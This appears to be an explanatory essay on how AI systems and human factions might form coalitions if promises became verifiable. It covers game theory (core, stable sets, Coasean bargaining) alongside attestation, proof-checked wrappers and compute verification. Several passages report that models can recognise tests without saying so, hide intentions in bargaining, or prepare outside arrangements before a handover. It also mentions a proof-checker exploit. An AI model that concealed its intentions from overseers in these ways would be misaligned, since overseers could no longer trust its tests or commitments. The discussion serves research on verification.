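# How coalitions of AI systems would form if commitments become verifiable

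## Coalitions, binding agreements and the promise of efficiency

Game theory studies situations in which each party, or player, gets a result that depends on what the others choose. The part of it called coalition formation deals with which players join together. A coalition is a group of players who coordinate their actions by agreement. The firms in a cartel form a coalition, as do the states in a customs union or the signatories of an emissions treaty. They set prices, tariffs or pollution limits jointly, but pursue their own interest when dealing with outsiders.

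AI systems may become players of this sort, alongside human factions (groups that bargain as one party, such as states, companies or movements). Software might also let them make easily verifiable commitments, which human bargainers have mostly lacked. These are promises that other parties can check will hold before acting on them. An old idea in economics suggests that if such promises became common, AI systems and human factions would reach a single agreement that includes everybody and wastes nothing. Game theorists have found this idea sound for two well-informed players but unreliable for three or more.

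### Keeping an agreement and reaching one

Ray and Vohra's (2013) survey of the field, *Coalition Formation*, uses a cartel to distinguish two easily confused problems. The first is enforcement. Once several firms have signed an agreement to charge the monopoly price and split the market, each has a reason to undercut the others, and something has to stop it. The second is formation. Before anyone signs, each firm must decide whether to join, and it might do better by staying out while the others form a smaller cartel, because it would then face one large rival instead of many small ones. This second problem remains even if enforcement costs nothing.

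Coalition theorists assume that players can make binding agreements, which no signatory can gain by breaking. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, lists repeated dealings, social sanctions and the courts as things that might enforce an agreement, and is largely indifferent to which one does. Ray doesn't believe that agreements always bind, but makes the assumption to show what still goes wrong when they do.

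Binding agreements are a strong assumption for today's AI agents. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, point out that people can start and terminate such agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation to lose, and its assurances are only cheap talk unless a contract backs them. Verifiable commitments would change that, however they are proved, and would bring AI agents closer to the conditions that coalition theorists have described since the 1940s.

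Verifiable commitments would only partly create the conditions these theorists assume. Most of them also assume complete information, meaning that every player knows what every other player stands to gain. Proof that a party will keep its word doesn't show how badly it wanted the deal. So when a model with complete information predicts a bad outcome, it does so under more favorable conditions than verifiable promises alone would create.

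### One small table

Ray and Vohra give an example with three players who can contribute to a public good, something that benefits contributors and non-contributors alike. Clean air will do. The payoffs depend on who acts together:

| Who acts together | A gets | B gets | C gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| B and C, with A alone | 16 | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Nobody | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

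The other two pairs work the same way, with the roles switched.

The worth of a coalition is the total payoff it can secure and divide among its members. The pair B and C has a worth of 14, and the grand coalition, which includes every player, has a worth of 36. Dividing a coalition's worth assumes that payoffs are transferable, meaning that players can pass money, or something that serves as money, to one another at a one-to-one rate.

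Which outcomes are efficient depends on whether payments are possible. An outcome is efficient if no other feasible outcome is better for everyone. Without payments, the middle row of the table is efficient, because moving to the top row would leave A worse off by 4. With payments, the middle row is not efficient, because the three could move to the top row and divide its total of 36 so that A gets 17 and the others get 9.5 each, which is better for all of them. When payments are possible, the efficient outcomes are those with the largest total.

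Player A alone gets 6 if B and C stay apart and 16 if they team up. This effect of a coalition on players outside it is called an externality, and it means that A has no single worth. A partition function therefore lists a worth for each coalition under each way of grouping the other players. The older and simpler characteristic function lists one worth per coalition, whatever the others do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the field, set that number at what a coalition could guarantee itself if the outsiders did their worst. By that rule, A alone is worth 6. Ray objects that outsiders have no reason to be so "bloodthirsty", and in this table B and C would each have to give up 1 to keep A at 6 by staying apart.

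Whether an agreement looks stable can depend on the choice of tool. An equal split of 36 among three players gives each 12, which looks safe if each expects only 6 from walking out. But if each expects 16, they want 48 in total, and no split can satisfy them all. Ray would reserve characteristic functions for situations without externalities, such as voting or the division of a fixed sum.

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period relative to this one. At 0.9, a payoff of 12 next period counts as 10.8 today. At 0.5 it counts as 6, no more than a player in the table gets today without an agreement. A value near 1 represents patient players or fast bargaining. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to place AI agents near 1: people hurry to close a deal because their time is scarce, whereas an agent is limited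 by computing power rather than time and can haggle for months in many negotiations at once. This matters because many of the theory's sharpest results hold only when the discount factor is close to 1.

### The core, and why it can be empty

Suppose the grand coalition has formed and someone proposes a way to divide its worth. The proposal may fail if some smaller group could leave and make all its members better off. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving.

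It can be empty. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the standard case, a majority game in which any two of three players can take a prize of 1, all three together can also take 1, and a single player gets nothing. Call the shares a, b and c. For no pair to have a reason to leave, three conditions must hold:

a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1.

Adding the three inequalities counts each share twice, so 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3 and the shares must total at least 1.5, but the prize is only 1. If A, B and C agree on a third each, A and B can leave and take half each. C can then offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4, after which A can offer C 0.5, and so on without end.

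Ray and Vohra let the three players take slightly more than 1 jointly, while any pair can still take 1. The core stays empty until the joint prize reaches 1.5. At a joint prize of 1.2, full cooperation is the efficient outcome, but every way of sharing the 1.2 leaves some pair with less than the 1 it could get by itself.

An empty core means that every division is open to an objection, but this alone does not predict what the players will do. The endless bidding in the example requires that players can drop one deal for the next. If agreements bind permanently, the bidding stops as soon as two players sign, and whoever has not signed is left out. Which two sign depends on the rules for making proposals and on how far ahead the players look.

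### The Coase theorem and its version for AI agents

Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 work, Ray states the encouraging claim that bargains must be efficient provided that the parties have all the relevant information and can write binding agreements. Suppose a factory's smoke harms a neighbour. If the harm exceeds the factory's profit from polluting, the neighbour can pay it to stop. If the profit is larger, the factory can pay for the right to continue. Either way, they reach the arrangement with the largest total benefit. *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* (Robson 2012) distinguishes this efficiency claim from a stronger one, that the amount of pollution will also be the same whoever holds the legal right at the start. Both claims depend on low transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, negotiating, and writing and enforcing contracts.

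AI agents might greatly reduce those costs. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost, and that they will also make it cheaper to enforce commitments and verify identities. They call this shift the "Coasean Singularity". According to MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, the name refers to a different work by Coase, his 1937 paper on how transaction costs shape firms and markets. Shahidi and colleagues caution that agents are "not guaranteed" to make markets more efficient, because of externalities, imperfect alignment with the people they serve, and unequal information. They also leave superintelligent AI out of their analysis.

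Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes the bolder claim by applying Coase's 1960 argument itself to AI. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everyone has a personal agent to bargain over noise, traffic and fumes. If a factory wants to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents "form a bargaining coalition in a nanosecond" and name a collective price. Krier concedes that a state must still enforce the contracts, and that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later.

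Speed alone does not bring all 10,000 residents into the deal, because if they can combine in a nanosecond, so can any 6,000 of them. If a majority is enough to approve the factory's plan, its agent can pay those 6,000 and leave the rest in the smoke. If every resident has a veto, each can hold out for more. Krier addresses the hold-out problem by adding a club in which residents privately enter the least they would accept and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. That may well work, but the deal would then depend in large part on the club's rules and not only on the conditions of the theorem.

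### Why the trouble starts at three

Ray and Vohra confirm the Coasean claim for two fully informed players who can bind themselves, even when there are externalities. The players cooperate whenever both do better together than apart, because if one leaves, no coalition remains to free-ride on, and there is no third party to make either of them a better offer.

In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published a counterexample to the Coase theorem with three firms: two polluting factories and a laundry that suffers from their smoke. In thousands of dollars per period, the small factory alone earns 3, the large one 8 and the laundry 24. The two factories in partnership earn 15, the small factory and the laundry 31, and the large factory and the laundry 36. If both factories close and the laundry runs alone, it earns 40, the largest total available, and can pay the factories to shut. Yet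 the core is empty, meaning that no division of the 40 gives every pair at least what it could earn by itself. The three pairs' earnings add up to 82, and each firm belongs to two pairs, so the firms would need a total of 41 to keep every pair content. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) still treats this result, with its "endless recontracting", as a limit on private bargaining.

In a reply the same year, *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase accepted the arithmetic but disputed the conclusion. He followed the chain of broken two-party deals for six rounds, splitting each gain equally, and found that the firms' average earnings settled at about 4.3, 9.3 and 25.3. These total 39, so each firm could earn more in a three-way deal worth 40. Real contracts also carry penalties. If each factory owes the laundry 10 per period for reopening, and the laundry owes 20 per period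 to whichever factory it drops for a deal with the other, no firm gains by leaving the three-way deal.

Coase's penalty clauses are a good answer to how three firms stay together once they have signed, and almost anyone could use them if commitments were easy to verify. But the large factory and the laundry could then also sign first, with the same penalties, and lock the small factory out. Coase's remedy therefore addresses how a coalition is enforced, but not which coalition forms.

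Robson calculates that, if every combination of payoffs is equally likely, three-player games in which full cooperation is efficient have a non-empty core five times in six. This is only partly reassuring, because real payoffs are not uniformly distributed, and the core is always empty when any majority can take everything. Robson also shows that contracting costs can help. If the firms in the 1981 example must pay 3 for a three-way agreement and about 2.7 for any two-way one, the core is no longer empty, because side deals are no longer attractive. The three firms then share 37, however, which is less than the 39 that any pair and the firm left out earned in total without these costs. Even so, the example challenges the hope that cheaper contracting always helps, because it also makes side deals cheaper.

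Exclusion and waste do not always go together. When two players take a prize of 1 that the third could not have enlarged, the third gets nothing, but no value is lost. If all three together could have had 1.2, the same agreement wastes a sixth of it. In the clean-air table, the outsider does best, getting 16 while each member of the pair gets 7, and the three together lose 6 of a possible 36. Whom an agreement leaves out and how much value it loses are therefore separate questions for any model, experiment or real coalition.

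## What AI systems and people could prove about their promises

Coase's penalty clauses work only if someone can collect the penalties, which coalition theorists assume is possible. At the end of 2026, AI systems and human factions could meet that assumption for narrow promises about money, files or bookings, but they are much further from meeting it for promises never to do something anywhere.

Calling a commitment "verifiable" can mean that there is proof of which program the other side is running, proof of what that program will do, or an arrangement that makes breaking the promise impossible or unprofitable. One of these doesn't imply the others. For example, a bank guarantee makes default costly but doesn't reveal the debtor's plans, and a program's digital fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show what it will do.

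### Which program is running

Remote attestation lets one party to an agreement check what program is running on the other's computer. It relies on processors with a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. When a program loads there, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the program changes, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The party doing the checking verifies the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the code both sides agreed on. If both checks pass, the agreed code is running on a genuine chip.

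The parties must still trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), attackers can exploit a sealed area's power use and timing, and a chip must be replaced if its built-in cryptography becomes obsolete. As of April 2026, the secure modes of AI chips did not support work spread across several chips, though the chipmaker NVIDIA had indicated that a later generation would. Parties could therefore attest a small program that administers a contract, but not the training of a frontier model on thousands of chips.

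Attestation also covers only one machine, so proof that one copy of an AI system runs the agreed code doesn't rule out its operator running a different copy elsewhere.

### What the program will do

If the program is short, the other party can read it. An escrow program that releases money on receipt of a signed delivery note has few branches, and a careful reader or a proof tool can check them all. Game theorists have studied strategies that read each other's code. The reader must still trust that the machine is running the same code, which attestation can show, and that nothing outside the program can undo its effects.

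A language model is harder to check. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusted until the outputs scored well. They contain no written rule about keeping agreements that an inspector could look up. The inspector can run the model and watch what it does, but the situations that matter most for a promise, such as a rare chance to cheat unseen for a large gain, are the hardest to stage convincingly.

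Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have become less ambitious about closing this gap. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand networks fully to work that can help safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind. Lindsey also worries that reading a model's written reasoning will become less informative, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at thinking this way than earlier Claude models.

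Tools that translate internal activity into text are more promising. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a network's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this. Detecting such cases is useful to a developer, but their existence weakens any attempt to establish a model's honesty by testing it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, and Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

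A party deciding whether to trust a rival's model also needs to know when an explanation of how it works is wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several standard methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

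Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that networks are far easier to interpret than the field had feared, and he says researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, inspection may improve quickly. But Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that someone who can interpret an agent's decisions may still be unable to verify what it will do in a particular bargaining situation, especially when the agent has reason to hide its intentions.

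### Putting an opaque model in a wrapper

If nobody can vouch for a model, its partners can instead restrict what it can do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) places an agent inside an attested program called the Airlock, which holds the money and documents that the contract covers and is the agent's only channel to the world. Before each action, the agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that the action keeps to the contract under every response that the contract's model of the world allows. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, but checking it is easy.

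In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights in hotels and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. The agency earns a commission from one hotel, so its agent tries to book there. The hotel has no rating yet, and when the agent requests one, the hotel is rated 5. Because that is below the minimum, the agent cannot prove that the booking obeys the contract. The Airlock holds the agency's fee of 300 euros in escrow. It pays the agency once the agent proves that the trip is complete, without asking the family, and refunds the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first.

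This works even against a hostile agent, but the parties must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and hardware, and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world. Proof checkers can have bugs. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) gives a few lines of code that use a malformed number to get a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the proof language that Ciliberto and colleagues chose. Using several independent checkers would reduce that risk, but it would not show that the real system matches its formal description, which *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) treats as a separate assumption. The contract may also be badly written. Ciliberto and colleagues mention one that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match.

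Their construction covers one agent under one contract, and they have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough and without using too many resources. It also controls only what passes through the Airlock. An agent can prove that it won't spend a budget twice, because the Airlock holds the budget, but it cannot prove that its owner won't use other money to sign a rival deal elsewhere. This limit matters because coalition members often need that second promise from each other.

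### The Lean-Verified Handshake

*Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, ICML 2026) uses a wrapper to help opaque agents cooperate in the stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate but a lone cooperator does worst. Suppose two players get 4 each if both cooperate, a player who defects gets 3 whatever the other does, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. Cautious players may both defect to avoid the risk of getting 0.

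Now suppose each player declares "cooperate" or "defect" to a wrapper, which makes both cooperate if both declared "cooperate" and makes both defect otherwise. Declaring "cooperate" then gives a player a payoff of 4 or 3, while declaring "defect" always gives 3, so neither player can lose by declaring "cooperate". Ondras proves in Lean that a wrapper has this effect in every two-player game whose payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt, and in games of that kind with more players. Mutual defection can remain an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own declaration, but mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium where no other outcome would be better for everyone.

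The proof assumes truthful declarations. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, which appears to describe the same code, identifies this as the work's single trust assumption and says that an external attestation must faithfully reflect what the agent intends. Ondras only sketches how secure hardware might provide such attestations. The proof therefore does not resolve the difficulty of knowing what a neural network intends.

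The stag hunt is also an easy case, because nobody gains by defecting when their partner cooperates. In the clean-air table, a player who stays out while the other two cooperate gets 16, more than the 12 from joining. A single wrapper could still get all three to join if it left everyone with 6 whenever anyone declined. But if A declined, B and C could set up a second wrapper for the two of them and get 7 each. If A expects this, A will decline in order to get 16. Ondras's result does not cover this case, because it applies only to agents who all use the same wrapper.

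### Deposits, mediators and successors

Where nobody can prevent a breach, a deposit may make it unprofitable. Each party gives a sum to a holder, such as a bank or an attested program, and loses it if the others show that it cheated. If cheating brings a gain G and the others detect it with probability p, a deposit D deters a party that cares only about its average earnings when

p × D > G.

A factory that would gain 10 by reopening, with an even chance of getting caught, must therefore stake more than 20.

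The parties must trust both the holder of the deposit and the evidence of a breach. A program can check whether a payment has reached its own ledger, but someone has to report whether a factory has reopened. Ciliberto and colleagues leave open which events deposits should cover and what evidence should settle a claim. Deposits must also be large enough to deter cheating. An AI agent that owns nothing can't make a deposit unless its owner provides the money, and a developer that could gain a lasting lead over every rival by cheating may not own enough to offset that gain.

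Parties may fail to find terms because each conceals the least it would accept. Deposits don't solve this problem, but a mediator inside secure hardware could. The parties agree on a mediating program and use attestation to check that the hardware is running it. Each party sends its limits, encrypted so that only the program can read them. The program checks whether the limits overlap, announces either the terms of a deal or that there is none, and erases the rest.

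The parties must trust the hardware. If the mediator is a language model, they must also trust that it is impartial, which attestation cannot show. The parties can still lie to the mediator. For example, a seller who would accept 50 can enter 70 as the minimum price. The mediator keeps inputs private but doesn't guarantee that they are true, so it would not by itself supply the complete information that most coalition models assume.

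Leskelä considers an arbitrator with far more computing power than the parties, which would study each party and judge whether it intends to keep its promises. If the parties build the arbitrator together, each can watch for tampering. The arbitrator might have to be vastly more capable than the parties. Leskelä points out that nobody can predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that humans mostly don't understand even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The parties would pay for such a system only if the deals it made possible were worth more than its cost.

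They might also build a joint successor, a new AI system that pursues a compromise between their goals, and hand their resources to it. Leskelä traces the idea of merging goals to the cryptographer Wei Dai. After a complete handover, none of the original parties has the means to break the agreement. Before the handover, each party has to check that the training follows the agreed plan, that nobody has planted a hidden behavior, and that the others are giving up everything they have. The parties must also trust that training produced the intended goals, which is hard to confirm for a neural network. An agent that expects a handover could set something up in the outside world beforehand, and Leskelä thinks ruling this out would take a lot of resources.

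### Promises between states and developers

States and AI developers might promise each other to limit the size of training runs, or to test models before releasing them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of such promises into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a party declares took place as described and followed the rules. They must also confirm that the party has no undeclared computing, in known data centers or hidden ones.

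Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent verification methods. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. These need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state whose staff are loyal. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that parties could probably get around the technical methods until research advanced substantially.

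Two papers address how to check an operator's claims about its computing work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to hash and timestamp all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The operator would later have to show, on request, that its declared work matches the hashes. This method doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, but it doesn't establish whether the declared work was allowed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200 chip. The recordings include training hidden on a machine that was supposedly only serving a finished model. Both methods apply to known machines, so finding a secret data center would require other methods.

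Even a perfect check may test only a proxy for what the parties care about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation, for example, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to verify it directly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that rules and technical checks are not enough, because an agreement also needs an institution to resolve disputes and penalize violations. Published work on detection can also help violators avoid it, a risk that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges.

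### People and their institutions

A developer can prove which model it is running and give the other side a copy to test in a thousand staged situations, neither of which a person can do with their own brain. The model's weights also stay the same until someone changes them. For now, this gives AI systems less of an advantage than it might seem, because a model may recognize the tests and nobody can reliably read its intentions from its weights. Today, an AI agent can best prove promises that something outside it enforces, such as a wrapper that restricts its actions or a deposit it would lose by breaking them.

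Human institutions can use the same tools. A company can put money in escrow, and a ministry can let an attested program release funds when agreed conditions hold, without an official's approval. But these tools bind only what the institution hands over to them. An agent inside an Airlock can act only through it, whereas a government that delegates a fund to software keeps its police, its courts and perhaps the power to seize the computer. Leskelä notes that delegation makes a promise credible only if others already believe the delegation will not be reversed. The same doubt applies to an AI agent whose owner can replace it or run another copy.

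Leskelä expects promises to be harder to prove between some pairs of parties than others. Two AI systems built from shared components might verify each other's promises easily, while a system with an unfamiliar design might need a go-between that both sides trust. If so, the parties that can most easily prove their promises to each other could form agreements first, even if a wider agreement would be more valuable.

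## Theory: which coalitions last when players look ahead

Parties that can easily verify each other's promises may sign an agreement early, but it may not last. An outsider can make a member a better offer, or a member can leave in the hope of better terms. Theorists study such threats using what Ray and Vohra call the blocking approach. For each possible outcome, they work out which groups could overturn it, without specifying the order in which players make offers.

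In most of these models, the members of a coalition can carry out a joint plan, but each is free to leave. The models therefore show which agreements would survive without promises to stay, because everyone can foresee the consequences of leaving.

### Objections that would not last

A coalition blocks an outcome, or has an objection to it, if it can bring about another outcome in which all its members get more. The core is the set of outcomes without objections. It is a strict test because it excludes an outcome even when the result of the objection may not last either. For example, in the majority game, any two of three players can take a prize of 1. If A and B split the prize equally, B may accept C's offer of 0.6, which leaves C with 0.4. But A can then offer C half, and B ends up with nothing.

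In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed a solution that takes this into account, now called the stable set. It is a set of outcomes that is both internally and externally stable. Internal stability means that no coalition has an objection that leads from one outcome in the set to another. External stability means that, for every outcome outside the set, some coalition has an objection that leads from it into the set. An outcome in a stable set may therefore face objections, but only ones whose results would themselves be open to objection. The definition is circular, so one can test only a whole set, not a single outcome.

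In the majority game, the three outcomes in which two players take half each and the third gets nothing form a stable set. If A and B share the prize, only C would gain from switching to another of these outcomes, and C cannot do that alone. In any other division, at least two players have less than half, and those two can take half each. This rules out equal thirds, as well as a split of 0.6 and 0.4. One player always gets nothing, but the solution does not determine which one.

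The game has other stable sets. In a discriminatory stable set, one player gets a fixed share below a half and the other two can divide the rest in any way. For example, if everyone accepts that C gets 0.1, A and B can divide the remaining 0.9 in any way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described a stable set as a "standard of behavior", and the same game can have several.

### Judging a move by where it ends

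In 1974 the economist John Harsanyi argued that this solution treats coalitions as short-sighted. It dismisses a coalition's objection if another coalition would overturn the result, even though the first coalition may have wanted that to happen. If its members move from outcome x to y because they expect others to move on to z, they should compare z with x, and what they get at y hardly matters.

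Harsanyi replaced the single objection with a chain of objections. An outcome z farsightedly dominates x if a series of moves leads from x to z, each made by a coalition with the power to make it, and every member of that coalition gets more at z than at the outcome the coalition moves from. Because players compare their current outcome with z, and not with the next step, they can accept a temporary loss on the way.

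Suppose a single player produces nothing, any pair produces 3, and all three together produce 6. All three are cooperating, with 4 going to A and 1 each to B and C. B walks out, leaving A and C to share 3, say 2.4 for A and 0.6 for C. Then C walks out too, leaving everyone with nothing. All three can then sign a new agreement that gives them 2 each. B gave up 1 and C gave up 0.6, but each ends up with 2, and A signs because 2 is better than nothing. The equal split therefore farsightedly dominates the original one.

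Foresight can also protect an agreement. Suppose A and B have half each in the majority game. C would gain by going from 0 to 0.4 and then to 0.5, but it needs B for the first move, and a farsighted B would refuse because it can see that it would end up with nothing.

### Who decides what outsiders get

Harsanyi kept the older theory's convention that when a coalition moves, it also chooses the payoffs of everyone outside it. This is harmless for single objections, because the movers care only about their own payoffs. In a chain of objections, however, the outsiders' payoffs determine who has a reason to move next.

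Ray and Vohra (2015), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, reject this convention because it gives a coalition complete power over other players' payoffs. In the game with a total of 6, suppose C has less than 4 and wants an outcome of 1 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. Under Harsanyi's rules, C can take nothing and award all 6 to A. B can then take nothing and award all 6 to C. A and B, who now both have nothing, can then take 1 each and award 4 to C. The chain is valid because every mover ends with more than it had when it moved, even though a player who can produce nothing alone has no way to give anyone 6.

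By the same rules, no chain can end at the equal split of 2 each. Every outcome distributes the full 6, so the last move cannot benefit all three players and must come from a smaller group. But no pair can supply its members with the total of 4 that they get in the equal split.

The convention also rules out few outcomes. In *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games*, Béal, Durieu and Solal (2007) prove that under Harsanyi's rules, each stable set consists of a single division whenever some group smaller than the full set of players gains by cooperating. In the majority game, their theorem implies that every division is stable by itself unless it gives one player everything. A split of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 is therefore stable, as is a split into equal thirds.

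Ray and Vohra replace the convention with a principle they call coalitional sovereignty. Under it, a coalition that moves can divide only what it can produce itself, and coalitions from which it took no members stay together and keep their payoffs. For many of their results, they also assume that the players a departing member leaves behind stay together, and that their payoffs all rise, all fall or all stay the same. A farsighted stable set is a collection of outcomes that passes the two tests of 1944 when single objections are replaced by farsighted chains that follow these rules.

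In the majority game, the three half-and-half outcomes also pass the new tests. Nobody gets more than half in any of them, so when A and B share the prize, neither can gain from a chain of moves that ends at another of the three. C would gain, but C alone can't change what A and B get. Two players can therefore exclude the third even when all of them look ahead.

### When everybody ends up inside

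Farsighted players are more likely to include everyone when doing so produces something extra. Ray and Vohra prove that a single division can form a farsighted stable set exactly when it is separable. A division is separable if, whenever some groups could supply their own members' shares without the rest, some group among the remaining players could do the same for its own members. Any division that gives every smaller group strictly more than it could produce alone is separable. In the game with a total of 6, these are the divisions in which everyone gets something and nobody gets 3 or more.

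Each of these divisions, from 2 each to 2.9, 2.9 and 0.2, is therefore stable by itself. Everyone cooperates and no value is lost, but the shares can be very unequal. The proof uses the kind of chain that led from 4, 1 and 1 to the equal split. Players who would do better under the target division leave one by one, and then the coalitions needed for that division form.

Foresight may prevent waste even when the core is empty. Suppose any pair can take 1 and all three players together can take 1.2. In a supplement to their paper, Ray and Vohra show that any farsighted stable set of such a three-player game contains only agreements among all three players. An agreement between two players, which leaves the extra 0.2 unclaimed, cannot last. One member can leave and reduce everyone to zero, after which all three sign a deal that gives that member more than before.

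This favors efficiency, but only under certain conditions. The member who leaves must be confident that the others will resume negotiating. It must also be free to leave, since a promise never to leave would block the first step of the chain. The result also concerns games without externalities, so it does not cover the clean-air example, in which the player left out does best.

Ray and Vohra did not know in 2015 whether every game with transferable payoffs has a farsighted stable set. William Lucas had found a ten-player game with a core but no stable set under the older, 1944 definition, though that game does have a farsighted one. Without transferable payoffs, a game can lack both kinds. Suppose A and B would get 3 and 2 respectively if they paired up, B and C would get 3 and 2, and C and A would get 3 and 2. A then prefers B as a partner, B prefers C, and C prefers A. Whichever pair forms,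 one of its members would rather pair with the outsider, who would accept. Payments might break this cycle, but they may not work for parties whose goals money cannot serve.

### Voting and vetoes

When cooperation among all players adds nothing, as in the majority game, stability depends on which players can win without which others. Ray and Vohra study games in which a coalition either wins the whole prize or gets nothing. These games fit votes and other contests for control. A veto player is one who belongs to every winning coalition.

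If every player has a veto, any division that gives everyone something is stable by itself. One player can threaten to leave unless it gets a bigger share, but so can all the others.

Now suppose that A has a veto but needs either B or C to win. The core contains only the division that gives A everything, because if B or C gets a share, A and the other player can both gain by forming a coalition without them. For farsighted players, one stable collection consists of all divisions in which A gets 0.6 and B and C share 0.4 in any way. If A has less than 0.6, A can leave, so that nobody wins, and all three then sign an agreement that gives A 0.6. If A has more than 0.6, B and C can leave together, with the same effect. Within the collection, B and C can gain only at each other's expense. If B leaves to get more, A and C still have the whole prize and no reason to let B back in on better terms.

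The figure of 0.6 was arbitrary. Ray and Vohra show that any share for A strictly between 0 and 1 gives a farsighted stable set, and that this game has no others. So B and C can together hold down A's share even though they can't replace A, but the theory doesn't determine by how much.

The result is also sensitive to small changes in the payoffs. If all three players together can take 1.02 instead of 1, while A with either partner can still take only 1, none of the collections just described is stable. Each farsighted stable set is now a single division in which B and C get less than 0.02 each and A gets more than 0.98. An extra 2 percent from including everyone therefore changes A's predicted share from any amount to nearly everything. Real bargainers rarely know their joint gains to within 2 percent, so this part of the theory is a poor guide to the shares they would agree on.

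Without a veto player, there is often a simple solution even if the players are unequal. Suppose A has two votes, B, C and D have one each, and three votes win. The winning coalitions with no member to spare are A with any one of the others, and B, C and D together. If A's share of the payoff is two thirds and each other player's is one third, the shares in each of these coalitions add up to exactly 1. Ray and Vohra show that when such shares exist, the outcomes in which one of these coalitions forms and gives its members their shares make up a farsighted stable set. A therefore gets twice as much as a weaker player would when it is included, but it is not sure of being included.

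### Hopeful and fearful chains

A farsighted stable set excludes an outcome if some chain of moves leads its movers to a better one. This standard is optimistic, because other chains might start with the same move and end badly. Michael Chwe's *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (1994) proposes a pessimistic standard, the largest consistent set, for coalitions that form freely and can't make binding contracts. An outcome is stable relative to a set if every possible departure from it might end, perhaps after further moves, at an outcome in the set where at least one of those who departed is no better off. A set is consistent if it contains exactly the outcomes that are stable relative to it. The largest consistent set contains all the others.

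Chwe meant to rule out only what could not possibly last, which is very little in the majority game. Béal and colleagues, who follow Harsanyi's convention about outsiders, show that every division that gives all three players something survives. One such division gives A 0.98 and B and C 0.01 each. B and C could leave and take half each, but A might then offer C 0.6 and keep 0.4, which would leave B with nothing. If B fears this enough, B will settle for 0.01, even though A might never make the offer and C might refuse it.

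*Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* (Vohra and Ray, 2018) gives an example of how optimism can go wrong. Two players, A and B, each get 1 under the present arrangement. A can dissolve it, which leaves both with nothing. B can then choose between two final outcomes: 10 for each player, or 20 for B and nothing for A. The farsighted stable set contains only these two outcomes. It excludes the present arrangement because A could dissolve it in the hope of getting 10. But B would choose the outcome that gives B 20, so a sensible A would keep the present arrangement.

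Chwe's set correctly includes the present arrangement, but the same reasoning can give the wrong answer in other cases. If B's payoff of 20 were only 5, B would choose the outcome that gives each player 10, so A should go ahead. Chwe's set would still include the present arrangement, because A might fear a choice that B has no reason to make.

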